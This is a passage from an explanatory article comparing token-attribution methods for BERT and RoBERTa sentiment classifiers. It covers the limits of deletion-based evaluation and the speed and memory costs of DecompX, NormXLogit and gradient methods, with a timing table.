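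Edin and colleagues did not test LogAt, but their results support the use of DecompX as a standard. On long reviews, DecompX was the best of eight methods for two models trained on IMDB film reviews. Its rescaled scores were 0.75 for BERT and 0.44 for RoBERTa, so even the best method can do much worse on one encoder than on another.

Another criticism is that a deletion test is itself a way of measuring importance. A search over deletions would, by definition, find the order with the highest AOPC. A high score therefore shows agreement with the effect of removing tokens together, which is only one sense of "contribution". It gives little evidence about a token's contribution as a term in a sum. A stricter test, sensitivity-n, compares the total score of a group of tokens with the change in the output when the whole group is removed. There is no reason to expect token logits to pass it, because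 nothing ties their total to the model's output.

Even a very good ranking would not confirm Abbasi and colleagues' explanation for it. Token logits might rank "mediocre" and "bad" highly because each vector preserves its own word, or because the negative judgement has spread to every position but is strongest near the words that cause it. In either case, the ranking should be better than chance. If the first explanation is right, the logit at "is", next to "mediocre", should depend mainly on "is". If the second is right, that logit should fall sharply when "mediocre" is masked. Deletion tests record only the prediction at [CLS], so they can't distinguish the two explanations.

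### Speed and memory

The practical advantage of token logits is much clearer. Abbasi and colleagues timed the methods on BERT with 512-token texts, first one at a time and then in the largest batches that fit in 48 gigabytes of GPU memory.

| Method | Seconds per text, one at a time | Seconds per text, largest batch |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient Norm | 0.78 | 0.0076 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.79 | 1.41 |
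| DecompX | 2.36 | 2.36 |
| NormXLogit | 0.36 | 0.0005 |

DecompX and NormXLogit take about the same time on short texts processed one at a time. With 40 tokens, DecompX takes 0.39 seconds and NormXLogit takes 0.36. As texts get longer, NormXLogit's time stays almost constant, while DecompX's grows quickly beyond 120 tokens.

Processing texts in batches makes the difference very large. At these rates, a million texts of 512 tokens would take NormXLogit a little over eight minutes, the simplest gradient method about two hours, and DecompX about 27 days on the same GPU. For detailed study of a handful of predictions, DecompX's better rankings are worth the few seconds it needs. Token logits are more useful for searching a large collection for words that a classifier may be relying on, as long as someone then checks the results with a more reliable method.
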